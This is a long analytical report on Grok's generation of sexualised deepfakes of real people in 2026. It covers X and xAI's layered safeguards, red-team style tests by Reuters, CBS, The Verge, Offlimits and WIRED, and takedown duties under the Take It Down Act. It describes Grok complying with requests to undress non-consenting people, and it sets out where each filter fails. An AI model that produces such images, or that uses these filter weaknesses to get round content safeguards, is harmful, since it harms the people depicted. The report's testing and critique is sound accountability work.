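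The accounts also differ on the standalone app. xAI told the Commissioner that the block covered Standalone Grok, which includes the app, but the lawyers named only Grok on X, the @Grok account and the chatbot at Grok.com. The Amsterdam judge asked why the app was apparently left out.

### One request, layer by layer

Several safeguards are now meant to stop a Grok user from turning a photo of a colleague in office clothes into a picture of her in underwear that other people can see. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026) contains the fullest public list from X Corp. It is a letter from the company's head of global government affairs to a committee of the British Parliament, which had asked how X prevented the use of Grok for violence against women and girls. Fernández used the words "X understands" when describing the model's safeguards because xAI builds the model.

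**Access.** Users need a paid subscription to use the @Grok account and, since some time before June, the Imagine tab of Standalone Grok. This keeps out people who won't pay, including many who would have joined in on impulse after seeing others do it. X instead said that the limit would help ensure that people who abused the account "can be held accountable", and its lawyers told the Dutch court that nobody could now generate images there anonymously.

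Requiring payment has an obvious weakness as a safeguard because it does not restrict what users can request. The accountability argument is not very convincing either. In January, thousands of users made their requests in public from X accounts that the company could already suspend. Before the scandal, xAI had used similar reasoning in its privacy assessment. It limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace misuse to an account and ban the user. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The Commissioner objected that xAI had not considered what would happen if many people generated them.

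The man's words then go through input filters, which are classifiers that reject certain kinds of request. xAI told the Commissioner that some of them look for particular keywords, such as "child". A keyword filter is fast and catches blunt requests, but it misses the same requests worded differently and can block innocent ones, such as a parent's request to brighten a child's birthday photo. A filter that reads only text also can't assess the woman's age or identity, because that information is in the photo. By June xAI was developing a tool that would consider the context of a request, which suggests the existing filters considered too little of it.

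The model can still refuse a request during generation, after it has passed the filter. According to Fernández, xAI trains its models to recognise and decline harmful requests, and gives them standing instructions, known as a system prompt, with a basic refusal policy. Both can catch wording that no keyword list contains. But training doesn't guarantee a refusal, and the model may accept a rephrased version of a request it has just refused. Fernández says the policy covers requests that "indicate an intent to cause serious harm". A man who wants to see his colleague in underwear is unlikely to express such an intent, so the policy doesn't obviously cover his request.

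The image classifier is an output filter that checks the finished picture, regardless of how the request was worded. It should be good at recognising nudity but has more trouble with women in underwear, because it must then also determine whether the woman is real.

The company must also decide how high a classifier's confidence must be before it blocks a picture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 pictures break the rules. A high threshold might block 300 of these and 20 legitimate pictures, letting 200 violations through. A lower threshold might block 450 violations, but also 900 legitimate pictures. According to Fernández, X's own moderation systems remove posts automatically when their confidence is high and send less certain cases to human reviewers. That is sensible for posts in general, but a picture from the @Grok account is public as soon as it appears, so people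 see it before any later review.

**Matching against known CSAM.** xAI also compares material with lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, including those of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This reliably catches copies of already identified images, for instance when a user uploads one for editing. It can't recognise an abusive image that Grok has just made, because no list contains its hash yet, a problem Ars Technica raised in its report on the 3 January statement. The lists also don't cover images of adults, so this safeguard wouldn't help the woman in the office.

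**Sharing.** The man still has to post the picture or send its link, unless he used the @Grok account. On X, the picture falls under the X Rules, which ban non-consensual nudity and apply to generated images and to the @Grok account's own posts. X uses automated systems to look for violations, and users can report them. If he sends the picture to three friends in a private chat, it probably won't reach the automated systems or anyone inclined to report it. xAI also searches social media, but it can find only what is visible to it.

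Fernández also lists settings that users can change to protect themselves, such as hiding posts from everyone but approved followers, blocking particular accounts and choosing who may reply. These settings make it harder for strangers to find a user's photo or abuse her in her own thread, but they don't stop a colleague who already has the photo from uploading it to Grok.com.

X may suspend users who make sexualised deepfakes with Grok. But X Corp. told the Commissioner that it suspended users for "repeated or egregious" violations, so a first bikini picture might not lead to suspension. xAI says it reports users to the police where appropriate. On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a user for the first time, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It accused him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material and asked for damages, according to Stanciuc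 (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

Penalties can stop a persistent offender and may deter others, but they come after the harm and depend on someone identifying the offender. Harrison Dupré reported in November that, according to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, xAI's reports almost always lacked key information, which made more than 90% of them useless. If the police can't act on a report, the threat of 3 January is much weaker, even for the most serious material.

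These layers tend to fail on the same requests. When a user uploads an ordinary photo of a clothed woman and words the request indirectly, the request filter has difficulty catching it, the model's training may not stop it either, and hash matching doesn't apply. Blocking the result then depends almost entirely on the image classifier recognising that the woman is real and that she has been undressed in the picture.

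### "Users bear primary responsibility"

X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. said that anyone who asks the @Grok account for a picture initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI argued that the user who writes the request is the one who collects and uses the information. Both added that users did this for personal and artistic purposes, so the companies did not need the consent of the people depicted.

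The companies' argument has some merit, because the man in the example chose the victim, supplied the photo and knew that the colleague had not agreed. Few people would blame the maker of ordinary photo-editing software if he had made the same picture by hand on his own computer. But xAI, unlike the maker of such software, receives every request on its servers and produces every picture there. On X, an account that xAI operates then posts the picture. The Commissioner rejected the companies' argument on similar grounds.

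The companies also said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent NCII and CSAM and acted immediately when they learned of any. This is a weaker claim than the one in the lawyers' March letter, because a company can take reasonable steps and still produce forbidden images. It is also hard to assess without figures. X Corp. said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not say from what total. In a privacy assessment updated the same month, it cited the events of late December as evidence that its incident response worked.

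xAI gave the Commissioner no figures on how well its measures worked for Standalone Grok. In their response to the preliminary findings, both companies agreed to annual independent audits of all three access points, with statistics on the effectiveness of the safeguards, and to quarterly progress reports.

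## Tests of the safeguards between January and May 2026

Without figures from xAI, outsiders had to test whether the January safeguards worked. Some asked Grok for images that it should have refused. With enough requests, they could measure how often Grok complied, but not how many such images it made in a day, because that also depends on how many other people were asking. Others searched X for images that Grok had already made, which left out any that users of Standalone Grok and Grok on X kept private.

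### Late January

On 15 January, the Associated Press found that it could still edit images outside the @Grok account. The next day, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photos of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had then posted such material on X. According to an extract quoted in the Amsterdam District Court's judgment, the newspaper saw no sign of moderation, and anyone with an account could watch the clip within seconds. X's announcement referred only to editing images, so a lawyer might argue that it did not cover videos.

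*X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), by the American broadcaster CBS News, describes a test on 26 January in which a CBS reporter agreed to be the subject. Grok edited an image of the reporter to show them in a bikini, both in the free standalone app and in the tool for verified users on X. The app did so when CBS used a device in Britain and when CBS made the device appear to be in Belgium or the United States. X had promised to block such images where they were illegal. Either the block did not cover the app, or X considered the edit lawful in all three places.

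Grok told CBS that it treated the edit as fiction because it did not know who was in the photo. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how its filters work, but this one is consistent with the result. A system that behaved this way would protect film stars better than private people, who made up most of January's victims. xAI responded to CBS's request for comment with what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

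### The Reuters retest

Reuters published the most informative test of the period on 3 February 2026, in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. For each picture, they invented a story in which the subject was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit.

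The reporters gave their requests to the chatbot. Reuters observed separately that the public @Grok account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The fullest version of the story, The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, gives these results:

| Round | Requests | Requests that produced sexualised images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
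| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change at xAI or from chance. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight if nothing had changed. The true probability is probably higher, because some requests were made in the same conversation and so were not independent.

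The second round is a fairer test of the pledge because xAI may not have completed the block outside the @Grok account until 20 January. Some of the first 55 requests may have been made while xAI was still installing filters. The second round began a week after that date, and Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests.

Many of Reuters' requests gave Grok explicit reasons to refuse, which a real abuser has no reason to do. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. Reuters did not publish how many of the ten failed requests carried such warnings. Even if all ten had included the warning about vulnerability, Grok would still have complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or about three quarters.

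Across both rounds, 24 requests failed, and Grok responded to only seven of them with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases it gave no reply, returned a generic error or produced a picture of a different, apparently invented person. Such a picture protects the person in the photo as well as a refusal does. An error message is harder to interpret because it could come from a filter or an overloaded server.

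Reuters gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Their refusals weaken the defence that no company can prevent every abuse. Companies may be unable to block every ingenious request, but in these tests the user had often said that the subject did not consent.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not generate any. Their results are therefore relevant to January's promise about "revealing clothing such as bikinis" but do not show how Grok would have handled more explicit requests. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including one about changes between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same reply it had sent CBS.

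### Photos of men

In early February, a reporter at the technology site The Verge described uploading photos of himself and asking Grok to remove his clothing. Grok did so for free in the standalone app, on the website and in the chat function on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The website did not require an account. Grok sometimes blurred the result but "rarely resisted", and in some images it added nudity he had not requested. xAI sent its automatic reply.

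According to ProPakistani's summary of the findings, *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026), Grok appeared to have stopped undressing women in some cases but did not consistently apply the same restrictions to men. One man's experience can't establish how large that difference was. Reuters' reporting can't either, because it did not give separate success rates for photos of men and women.

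X had promised to protect "real people", so a gap for men breaks the promise as much as a gap for women would. xAI may have tuned its filters to the pictures that caused the outcry, most of which showed women. Sexualised pictures of men are also harder for an image classifier to catch in one respect. Pictures of bare-chested men are usually innocent, and a filter that allows them is less able to detect when a man's shirt has been removed from the original photo.

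The Reuters, CBS and Verge reporters used photos of themselves or of colleagues taking part in the test, as responsible testing requires, so the resulting pictures were not NCII. That would be a poor defence for X, because Grok could not know who had consented, and in the Reuters test the users had told it that the subjects had not.

### Checks in Brazil and the Netherlands

Brazil's data protection, federal prosecution and consumer affairs authorities warned X in January. X responded that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. On 11 February the authorities called the response insufficient. Preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still generating sexualised content involving children and non-consenting adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data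 Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutors Office and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). X had also supplied no technical documentation or other evidence that its measures worked.

X's figures for deletions and suspensions don't measure how Grok responds to new requests, so they could not establish whether the safeguards worked. A rise in deletions may mean that the company has become better at finding posts or that there are more to find.

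The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which was suing the companies, told the companies' lawyers on 9 March that its own tests still produced forbidden material. The lawyers replied the same day that they could not verify this, and asked for the account, the tool, the exact requests, the dates and the results so that the companies could investigate. The request was fair, because engineers need to reproduce a failure before they can fix it, but it seems inconsistent with the automatic reply xAI sent to journalists who wrote about their own tests.

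Offlimits ran further tests after the meeting and sent examples on 11 March. In one, Grok had turned a photo of a real man into a video that placed him in a sexualised context. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for his consent. Offlimits also said that such material was easy to produce with either a free or a paid account.

Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes this as a courtroom demonstration on 9 March. However, the judgment dates the hearing to 12 March, and Offlimits submitted screenshots to the judge. A single video can't establish a success rate, but it is enough to refute the lawyers, who three days before the test had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. It also suggests that the weakness with photos of men had lasted into March.

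### NBC News searches X

In April NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people publicly visible on X, all posted within the previous month, according to a statement by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group (NCOSE (2026)). Grok had edited pictures of women, many of them pop stars or actresses, to put them in more revealing clothing. X responded that it prohibited such use of its tools.

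NBC's count of "dozens" is a minimum, because it includes only the images its reporters found and depends on where and how long they searched. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases in February and March, about 41 a day, over a period that partly overlapped with NBC's. NBC's count cannot be compared with the estimates of millions of images for January, which were extrapolated from large samples.

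NBC's review nevertheless showed that ordinary users were still obtaining sexualised images from Grok and publishing them on X three months after the pledge. Most of the test requests did not establish this, because the reporters at Reuters, CBS and The Verge showed only that Grok would make such images for people who were checking it.

### Evidence that things improved

The best evidence of improvement is AI Forensics' follow-up count. By 13–14 January, the share of the @Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites the same result as "close to 10%", so the figure was presumably just under ten. AI Forensics did not give the size of the new sample, so its margin of error cannot be calculated, but no plausible sampling error would explain so large a fall. Not all of the remaining images broke a rule,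 since the category also covers invented people and ordinary holiday photos.

The number of images showing people in minimal attire probably fell even more sharply than their share of all images. Verified users accounted for 22% of all images before X restricted image generation on the account to paying subscribers, AI Forensics reported, and for virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on at the same rate and few people subscribed in order to generate images, there would be 22 images after the restriction for every 100 before it. About 53 of the original 100 showed people in minimal attire, compared with roughly two of the 22, a fall of about 96%.

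The estimate is rough and covers only the @Grok account, but it agrees with Reuters' observation that the flood of images from that account had stopped. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine material that appeared to show minors, and it judged the material Grok could produce on the website and in the app to be far more explicit than what appeared on X.

### Half of what?

As evidence of improvement, X Corp. reported to the Canadian commissioner in March that violations by Grok had fallen by about half. The commissioner objected that, without the number of violations before the fall, nobody could tell how many sexualised deepfakes Grok was still producing.

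X Corp. could truthfully report that Grok's violations had fallen by half whatever the original number. In a hypothetical fall from 400 violations a week to 200, a few moderators could review every one that remained. If the fall were instead from 400,000 to 200,000, there would still be about one violation every three seconds.

The baseline was probably not the peak in sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for that period works out at more than 270,000 a day. Half of that would have left well over 100,000 a day on X, and nobody observed anything like that in March. X Corp. may have started its comparison later, after the first restrictions had taken effect, or it may have counted only violations that its staff or systems detected. A count of detected violations also falls when detection gets worse.

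xAI did not give the commissioner even a percentage for Standalone Grok, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. Without the company's figures, outsiders can't tell whether the number of forbidden images made there has fallen, or by how much.

In response to the commissioner's preliminary findings, the companies described further safeguards that they wrote "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems. The commissioner did not question the intention but pointed out that this wording was a prediction and did not show that the safeguards already worked.

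### How one measure can fall while another does not

Reuters' high success rates would contradict AI Forensics' steep fall only if both measured the same thing. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the three quantities can differ. It starts with 1,000 people who each ask the @Grok account for one forbidden image on one day.

| Situation | Requests | Success rate | Images made | Images visible on X |
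|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| A paywall keeps out four users in five | 200 | 80% | 160 | 160 |
| A better filter, but users try up to three times | 1,960 | 40% | 784 | 784 |
| Users move to Standalone Grok and post one image in ten | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80 |

With the paywall, a researcher counting images on X would see a fall of four fifths, while a tester with a paid subscription would see no change. Social Media Today argued that this is roughly what happened, and that xAI had restricted access to image generation instead of improving its guardrails. Restricted access explains much of the drop in volume, but not the fall in the share of images showing minimal attire.

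The better filter halves the success rate per request, which would look like a large improvement in a test of single requests. But if every attempt has the same 40% chance of success, 78% of users willing to try three times still get their image, barely fewer than before. That share would be lower if filters reject the same user's attempts more consistently, as real ones may. Still, a success rate per request makes a safeguard look more effective than it is when users keep trying.

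In the last row, only the place where people make the images has changed. Anyone monitoring X would report a 90% fall, and the other 720 images would be accessible only through links that outsiders do not have. Some users may well have switched in this way after January, since the restrictions came earliest and were clearest on the @Grok account, but no published figure shows how many did.

An image made in early January stays online until somebody removes it, even if Grok would refuse to make it today. An image found online in June therefore proves that removal failed, but it proves that the filters failed only if it was made after they were in place.

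## What the June 2026 investigation found

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED published an investigation into sexualised images and videos on Grok.com, and news outlets in several countries reported its findings. While NBC's search in April had covered X, WIRED looked at Standalone Grok, where outsiders can open an image only if they have its link.

According to the research group AI Forensics, it and WIRED had both reported on 7 January that people were using Grok.com to make fully explicit pornography. According to Futurism's timeline, which cites WIRED, the website was still producing graphic sexual images of people without their consent, free of charge, when X limited the @Grok account's image tools to subscribers on 9 January. By June, xAI had therefore had five months' notice of this kind of material on its own site.

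### What WIRED looked at

WIRED's reporters reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some photorealistic. Users had posted some of the links on X, some only days earlier, as International Business Times UK reported.

The women WIRED identified were well known and included celebrities and a member of the US Congress. Some of the material was fully explicit, and some showed partly clothed women in threatening scenes. One video on X depicted Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes and is the mother of one of Musk's children.

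It is less clear how many of the dozens of links WIRED found led to deepfakes. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, put the number of non-consensual deepfakes in the dozens, as did International Business Times UK. WIRED's own summary, quoted by Social Media Today, is less specific and describes dozens of links to sexualised images and videos, "including those created without the subject's consent". Some of these may therefore show nobody real. WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic, and if it counted those among the dozens, the number of deepfakes could be much lower.

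The emphasis on famous women may also be partly because reporters can recognise them. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in its sample of the @Grok account's pictures, but they appeared in only 6% of the images. If a man uploaded a photo of his neighbour to Grok.com and shared the result, a reporter who opened the link would probably take her for an invented woman unless the page gave her name or showed the original photo. Some of the apparently synthetic women may therefore be real people whom nobody at WIRED could identify. The investigation can't show whether users of Standalone Grok mainly target celebrities or whether celebrities are just easier for strangers to recognise.

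### The comparison with rival systems

WIRED also tried such requests on four other companies' systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused them as inappropriate. Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity in a captivity scene. Google declined to comment.

The test was very small. International Business Times UK identifies only two separate requests, which produced Gemini's mixed result. If the other systems received the same two, a system that fulfils half of all such requests would refuse both about one time in four. Three such systems would be much less likely to all refuse both by chance, so the test is better evidence about the rivals as a group than about any one of them.

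The choice of requests also favoured Grok's rivals. In *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, a report for a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) says the requests had already succeeded in Grok Imagine. Every image generator wrongly fulfils some requests, so a tester who collects one system's failures and tries them on other systems will nearly always find that the others do better, even if all of them fail equally often overall. A balanced test would also have tried Grok on requests that Gemini or ChatGPT had wrongly fulfilled.

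The Reuters test in January is stronger evidence on this point, because the reporters wrote their own requests and did not know which ones Grok would fulfil. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the rival systems refused and warned users against making non-consensual content.

Gemini refused every request in the Reuters test but not in WIRED's, probably because the requests were so different. Reuters asked for edits to photos of clothed people, whereas the picture Gemini made for WIRED placed a celebrity in a fantasy scene. Such a picture can be degrading without nudity, so a filter that checks for bare skin or requests to undress someone has little to detect.

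Together, the two comparisons are fairly strong evidence that Grok was more permissive than its main competitors. How much more permissive it was by June is unknown, because Reuters tested in January and WIRED's sample was very small.

### Silence, then removal

Neither xAI nor X answered WIRED's questions about the material, which began to disappear soon afterwards. International Business Times UK reported that the images and videos were no longer on Grok.com and that X had removed links to them for breaking its rules. Antipov wrote that only some of the Grok.com pages had stopped opening, so the removal may have been incomplete.

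X cited its rules when it removed the posts, which meant giving up the defence that those posts were satire or lawful adult content. xAI did not explain why the pages on Grok.com disappeared. Users can delete their own pages, but a batch of them disappeared shortly after a journalist's inquiry, so it is much more likely that the company removed them.

The timing was awkward for both companies, because on 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published findings against them. They disputed these, arguing that they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do with Grok, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). WIRED's discovery does not strictly contradict this, because the companies spoke only of illegal content, and a sexualised picture of an actress can break xAI's rules without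 being illegal in every country.

xAI had also committed to looking for problematic content itself instead of acting only on complaints, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The material WIRED found came down only after the magazine asked about it, which is harder to reconcile with that commitment. The new searches may have only just begun, but some of the links were on X, which belongs to the same corporate group as xAI and is surely one of the first places such a search should cover.

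### How experts judged it

Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit synthetic material for nearly a decade, said that Grok and X might have made some changes since January but had "not done a sufficient job" of bringing Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools. Because this claim compares Grok with its competitors, the Reuters comparison supports it better than WIRED's own test does.

Imran Ahmed, who founded and runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was harsher, saying that Musk had "knowingly added a perverse feature" to his platform with no regard for the predictable damage. The written warnings that campaigners issued in August 2025 are more direct evidence of what Musk knew than a collection of links, which can't establish it. Ahmed had also already been in a dispute with Musk, who sued the Center in 2023.

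Ahmed said of the June findings that it appeared explicit content was "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X", which is what WIRED had evidence for. The article that quotes him describes the January estimate by his organisation, the Center, as three million "explicit images", but the Center had counted sexualised images, a category that included people in ordinary swimwear.

According to Antipov, lawyers and specialists in online abuse were especially worried about the combination of an image generator and a social network. People who wanted to make and spread such pictures once needed separate tools and websites, and at least some skill. AI Forensics had made a similar point in January, saying that Grok's output was one click away from more than 500 million X users. A link to an unrelated nudification site would reach the same audience if posted on X, but a single corporate group controls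 both Grok and X, so it can delete the picture on Grok.com as well as the post on X. A social network unrelated to the image generator could remove only the post.

Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. This agrees with AI Forensics' measurement from mid-January and suggests that the improvement lasted for several more months, although the researchers did not provide a count. Some users may also have moved to private links.

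Users of Reddit and of deepfake forums complained that moderation had become stricter. Their complaints are useful evidence that something changed, because these users try the tool often and have no reason to flatter xAI. However, the complaints do not show how well Grok protects real people, since some users may have been angry that it had blocked lawful pictures of fictional adults.

Clubic reported that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked in late December, so users didn't need guides then. The guides suggest that Grok now refuses many direct requests and that a determined group of users is still looking for requests that work, but their existence doesn't show that they worked in June.

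### Hosting and generating

Headlines about WIRED's investigation described different failures. International Business Times UK and Clubic wrote that Grok continued to host deepfakes. Salvatico (2026), in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* for the Brazilian site Canaltech, wrote that Grok continued to generate fake nudes, although the evidence in the article was material that WIRED had found on the website. Social Media Today likewise wrote that Grok was "still generating deepfake nudes". Antipov went furthest, joking in the headline that xAI had not even tried to stop the deepfakes, although the article itself reports that the restrictions had become tighter.

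Hosting an old deepfake is a failure of removal, which an engineer would address by searching the company's stored images. Generating a new one is a failure of the filters, which would require changing the model or its classifiers. In its January brief, AI Forensics drew a related distinction between social networks, which mostly react to existing material, and chatbot makers, which must also anticipate what their chatbots will produce. On Grok.com, xAI has to both respond to existing material and anticipate what Grok will generate.

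WIRED couldn't tell how old its examples were, because Grok.com doesn't show when users created them. The date of a post on X gives only the latest possible creation date. An image linked in a post on 8 June, for example, could have been created the previous autumn.

Users can't have made any of the images before Grok Imagine launched in July 2025. The companies' lawyers said the worldwide safeguards were in place by 20 January, so nearly five of the product's ten or eleven months came after them. If users had made and shared such material at a constant rate, a little under half of what WIRED saw would be newer than the safeguards.

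The rate was certainly not constant. The January craze and the later filters would both make old images more common in the collection. But people tend to share pictures soon after making them, and WIRED found links that had appeared on X within days, so some of the images were likely recent. Several of the deepfakes probably date from after January, but the public evidence does not identify which ones. xAI presumably has the creation times on its servers and could have settled this by publishing them.

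WIRED could also have settled it by submitting the same requests to Grok in June, but International Business Times UK reports new results only for the four rivals. Evidence that Grok kept generating sexualised images of real people after the safeguards therefore comes mainly from other sources, particularly the Dutch test in March and the study of public conversations that ran until 27 March.

### Why "dozens out of hundreds" is not a rate

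The dozens of sexualised creations among the hundreds of links don't show that a tenth or a fifth of what people make with Grok Imagine is sexualised. Users keep most of their creations private and often share the ones they expect to attract attention. Journalists looking for deepfakes also tend to search where people post them. Both effects would make the proportion of sexualised material higher among the links than in everything Grok makes.

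WIRED's count, in the dozens, is a minimum and probably a very low one, because it leaves out every private image. AI Forensics noted that the "share" features of chatbots can make a conversation searchable even if nobody posts it on a social network, so an outsider may find somewhat more than the links on X.

The dozens of images found also don't show how well the filters work. If users asked Standalone Grok for a million forbidden images in a month, filters that stopped 99.9% of the requests would let through a thousand images, enough for a reporter to find a few dozen. Filters that stopped only half would let through 500,000, but a reporter with the same few days to search might find a similar number.

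### What the finding does prove

Whether the June material broke the January pledge depends on whether one uses X's wording or xAI's. Read literally, X's announcement of 14 January did not cover pages on Grok.com. But xAI told the Canadian commissioner that its block on deepfakes took effect on the website that same day, and its acceptable use policy had banned pornographic likenesses of real people since before the scandal. The explicit deepfakes were therefore not allowed on the website, even if users had made them all before the new filters arrived.

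Social Media Today argued that xAI may never be able to block all misuse, because a user can phrase a request in an almost infinite number of ways. This is a reasonable defence for failing to block a new image, but not for leaving it online. Once the image exists, xAI no longer has to guess what the user meant. It can take as long as it likes to examine the image and compare the face with those of well-known people. It could also limit the check to images for which a user has created a public link, presumably a small fraction of the total.

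By that standard, WIRED had found the easiest cases. The women were famous, the pictures were on xAI's own website, and users had advertised some of the links on a network under the same ownership. The quick clean-up shows that the companies could remove the material once somebody pointed it out. Until then, their own checks had either missed it or not led to its removal. A woman who is not famous cannot count on a magazine to find a picture of her that a user sends to a few friends.

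## How published images are found and removed

A published sexualised deepfake may come down because the person in it reports it or sends a legal notice, the company finds it in its own searches, software recognises it as a copy of a known image, or a journalist asks about it. WIRED's questions led to removals in June, but journalists ask about few images, mostly of famous people. Everyone else depends on the other routes, most of which the victim has to start.

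### Reports and the companies' own searches

X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. This was the only removal figure it gave, and it amounts to about one post for every 70,000 of the roughly 8.8 million daily users X had there in April 2025. Without the number of reports X received, nobody can tell what share of the reported posts it removed. The Commissioner had asked about deepfakes made by Grok, but X's answer covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on X in general, so some of the 126 posts may have had nothing to do with Grok.

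xAI gave no comparable figure for Standalone Grok, although it does count its reports of child material. In an April letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Fernández (2026), writing for xAI, put its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children at over 135,000 in 2025 and over 127,000 so far in 2026. That is about three times the previous year's daily rate, which could reflect better detection, more abuse or both.

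Counting NCII is harder, because an image of an adult doesn't show whether she consented. But xAI could at least count the pages it deletes after complaints. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) points out that American law requires companies to report CSAM, but that the Take It Down Act, the federal law on removing intimate images, doesn't require platforms to disclose how many they remove. The quarterly reports that both companies have promised the Canadian commissioner should include statistics on how well their removal procedures work.

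Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues worked through the reporting procedures of seven platforms step by step, including X but not Grok.com. They found that victims themselves have to look for the images and report them to each platform separately. Search engines and recommendation systems may treat these searches as a sign of interest and show the image to more people. X hides a reported post from the person who reported it but leaves it visible to everyone else until it decides on the report. X was the only one of the seven platforms that did not refer victims to any support organisation.

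The companies' own sweeps of X and other social media sites don't depend on someone reporting an image, but they can't find a link to one in a private chat. xAI has the picture on its own servers, though, and could look for it there.

### The Take It Down Act, step by step

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026.

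Under U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a platform must first explain in plain language how people can request removal. The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, then sends a written request. To be valid, it must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to locate the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information;
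- contact details.

She doesn't have to prove that the image is fake. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), she shouldn't need an account either, as its guidance for businesses says the Act protects people who don't use the platform.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. A complaint that doesn't identify the image well enough may therefore not trigger the deadline. Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", which the victim doesn't have to report separately. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a note on the Act by the law firm Orrick, lists this duty among the points that remain uncertain.

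If the platform does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, which enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The removal section gives her no right to sue the platform herself, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Platforms therefore risk large penalties if they wrongly refuse a request, but usually none if they wrongly remove an image. This incentive helps genuine victims, but the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for them, has warned that the Act has no safeguard against false complaints. Harlan and colleagues favour removing images first and checking afterwards, and regret that the Act does not require an appeals process. Their case for removing first is good for nude images, because losing a lawful picture for a few days usually does less harm than leaving an abusive one up for the same time.

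The Act leaves out many of the pictures that caused the January scandal. It defines an intimate image as one showing uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or women's nipples (Salon, 2026), or explicit sexual acts. An ordinary bikini picture shows none of these. Cartoons are a less certain case. Publishing a "digital forgery" is a crime only if a reasonable person could not distinguish the image from a real one. The removal section doesn't repeat that condition, so a platform might have to remove an explicit cartoon of a recognisable actress even though publishing it is not a crime under the Act.

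The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the duty began. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including X but not xAI, to remind them of the deadline. Within days of the start date, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered nudification tools and appeared to have no removal process. The letters threatened legal action but imposed no penalty.

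### Whether the Act covers images behind a link

The removal duty applies to an image "published on the covered platform". The Act doesn't define publishing or mention pages that people can open only with a link. A picture that stays in a user's own account is presumably not published. The case for calling it published is much stronger once the user shares a link that opens for anyone who has it. A small audience probably makes no difference, since the Act lists messages as a kind of user content and the FTC's guidance also mentions them.

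Grok.com is less clearly a covered platform than X. The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, as X does. It also covers those that publish or host NCII in the regular course of business. xAI could argue that Grok.com meets neither test because people go there to use a chatbot, not to talk to one another. Harlan and colleagues consider the definition unclear for AI companies that don't identify as hosts of user content. The FTC's letters to the nudification companies show that it will apply the Act to image generators, but those companies' main business is undressing people in images, so they fit the second test much better than Grok.com does.

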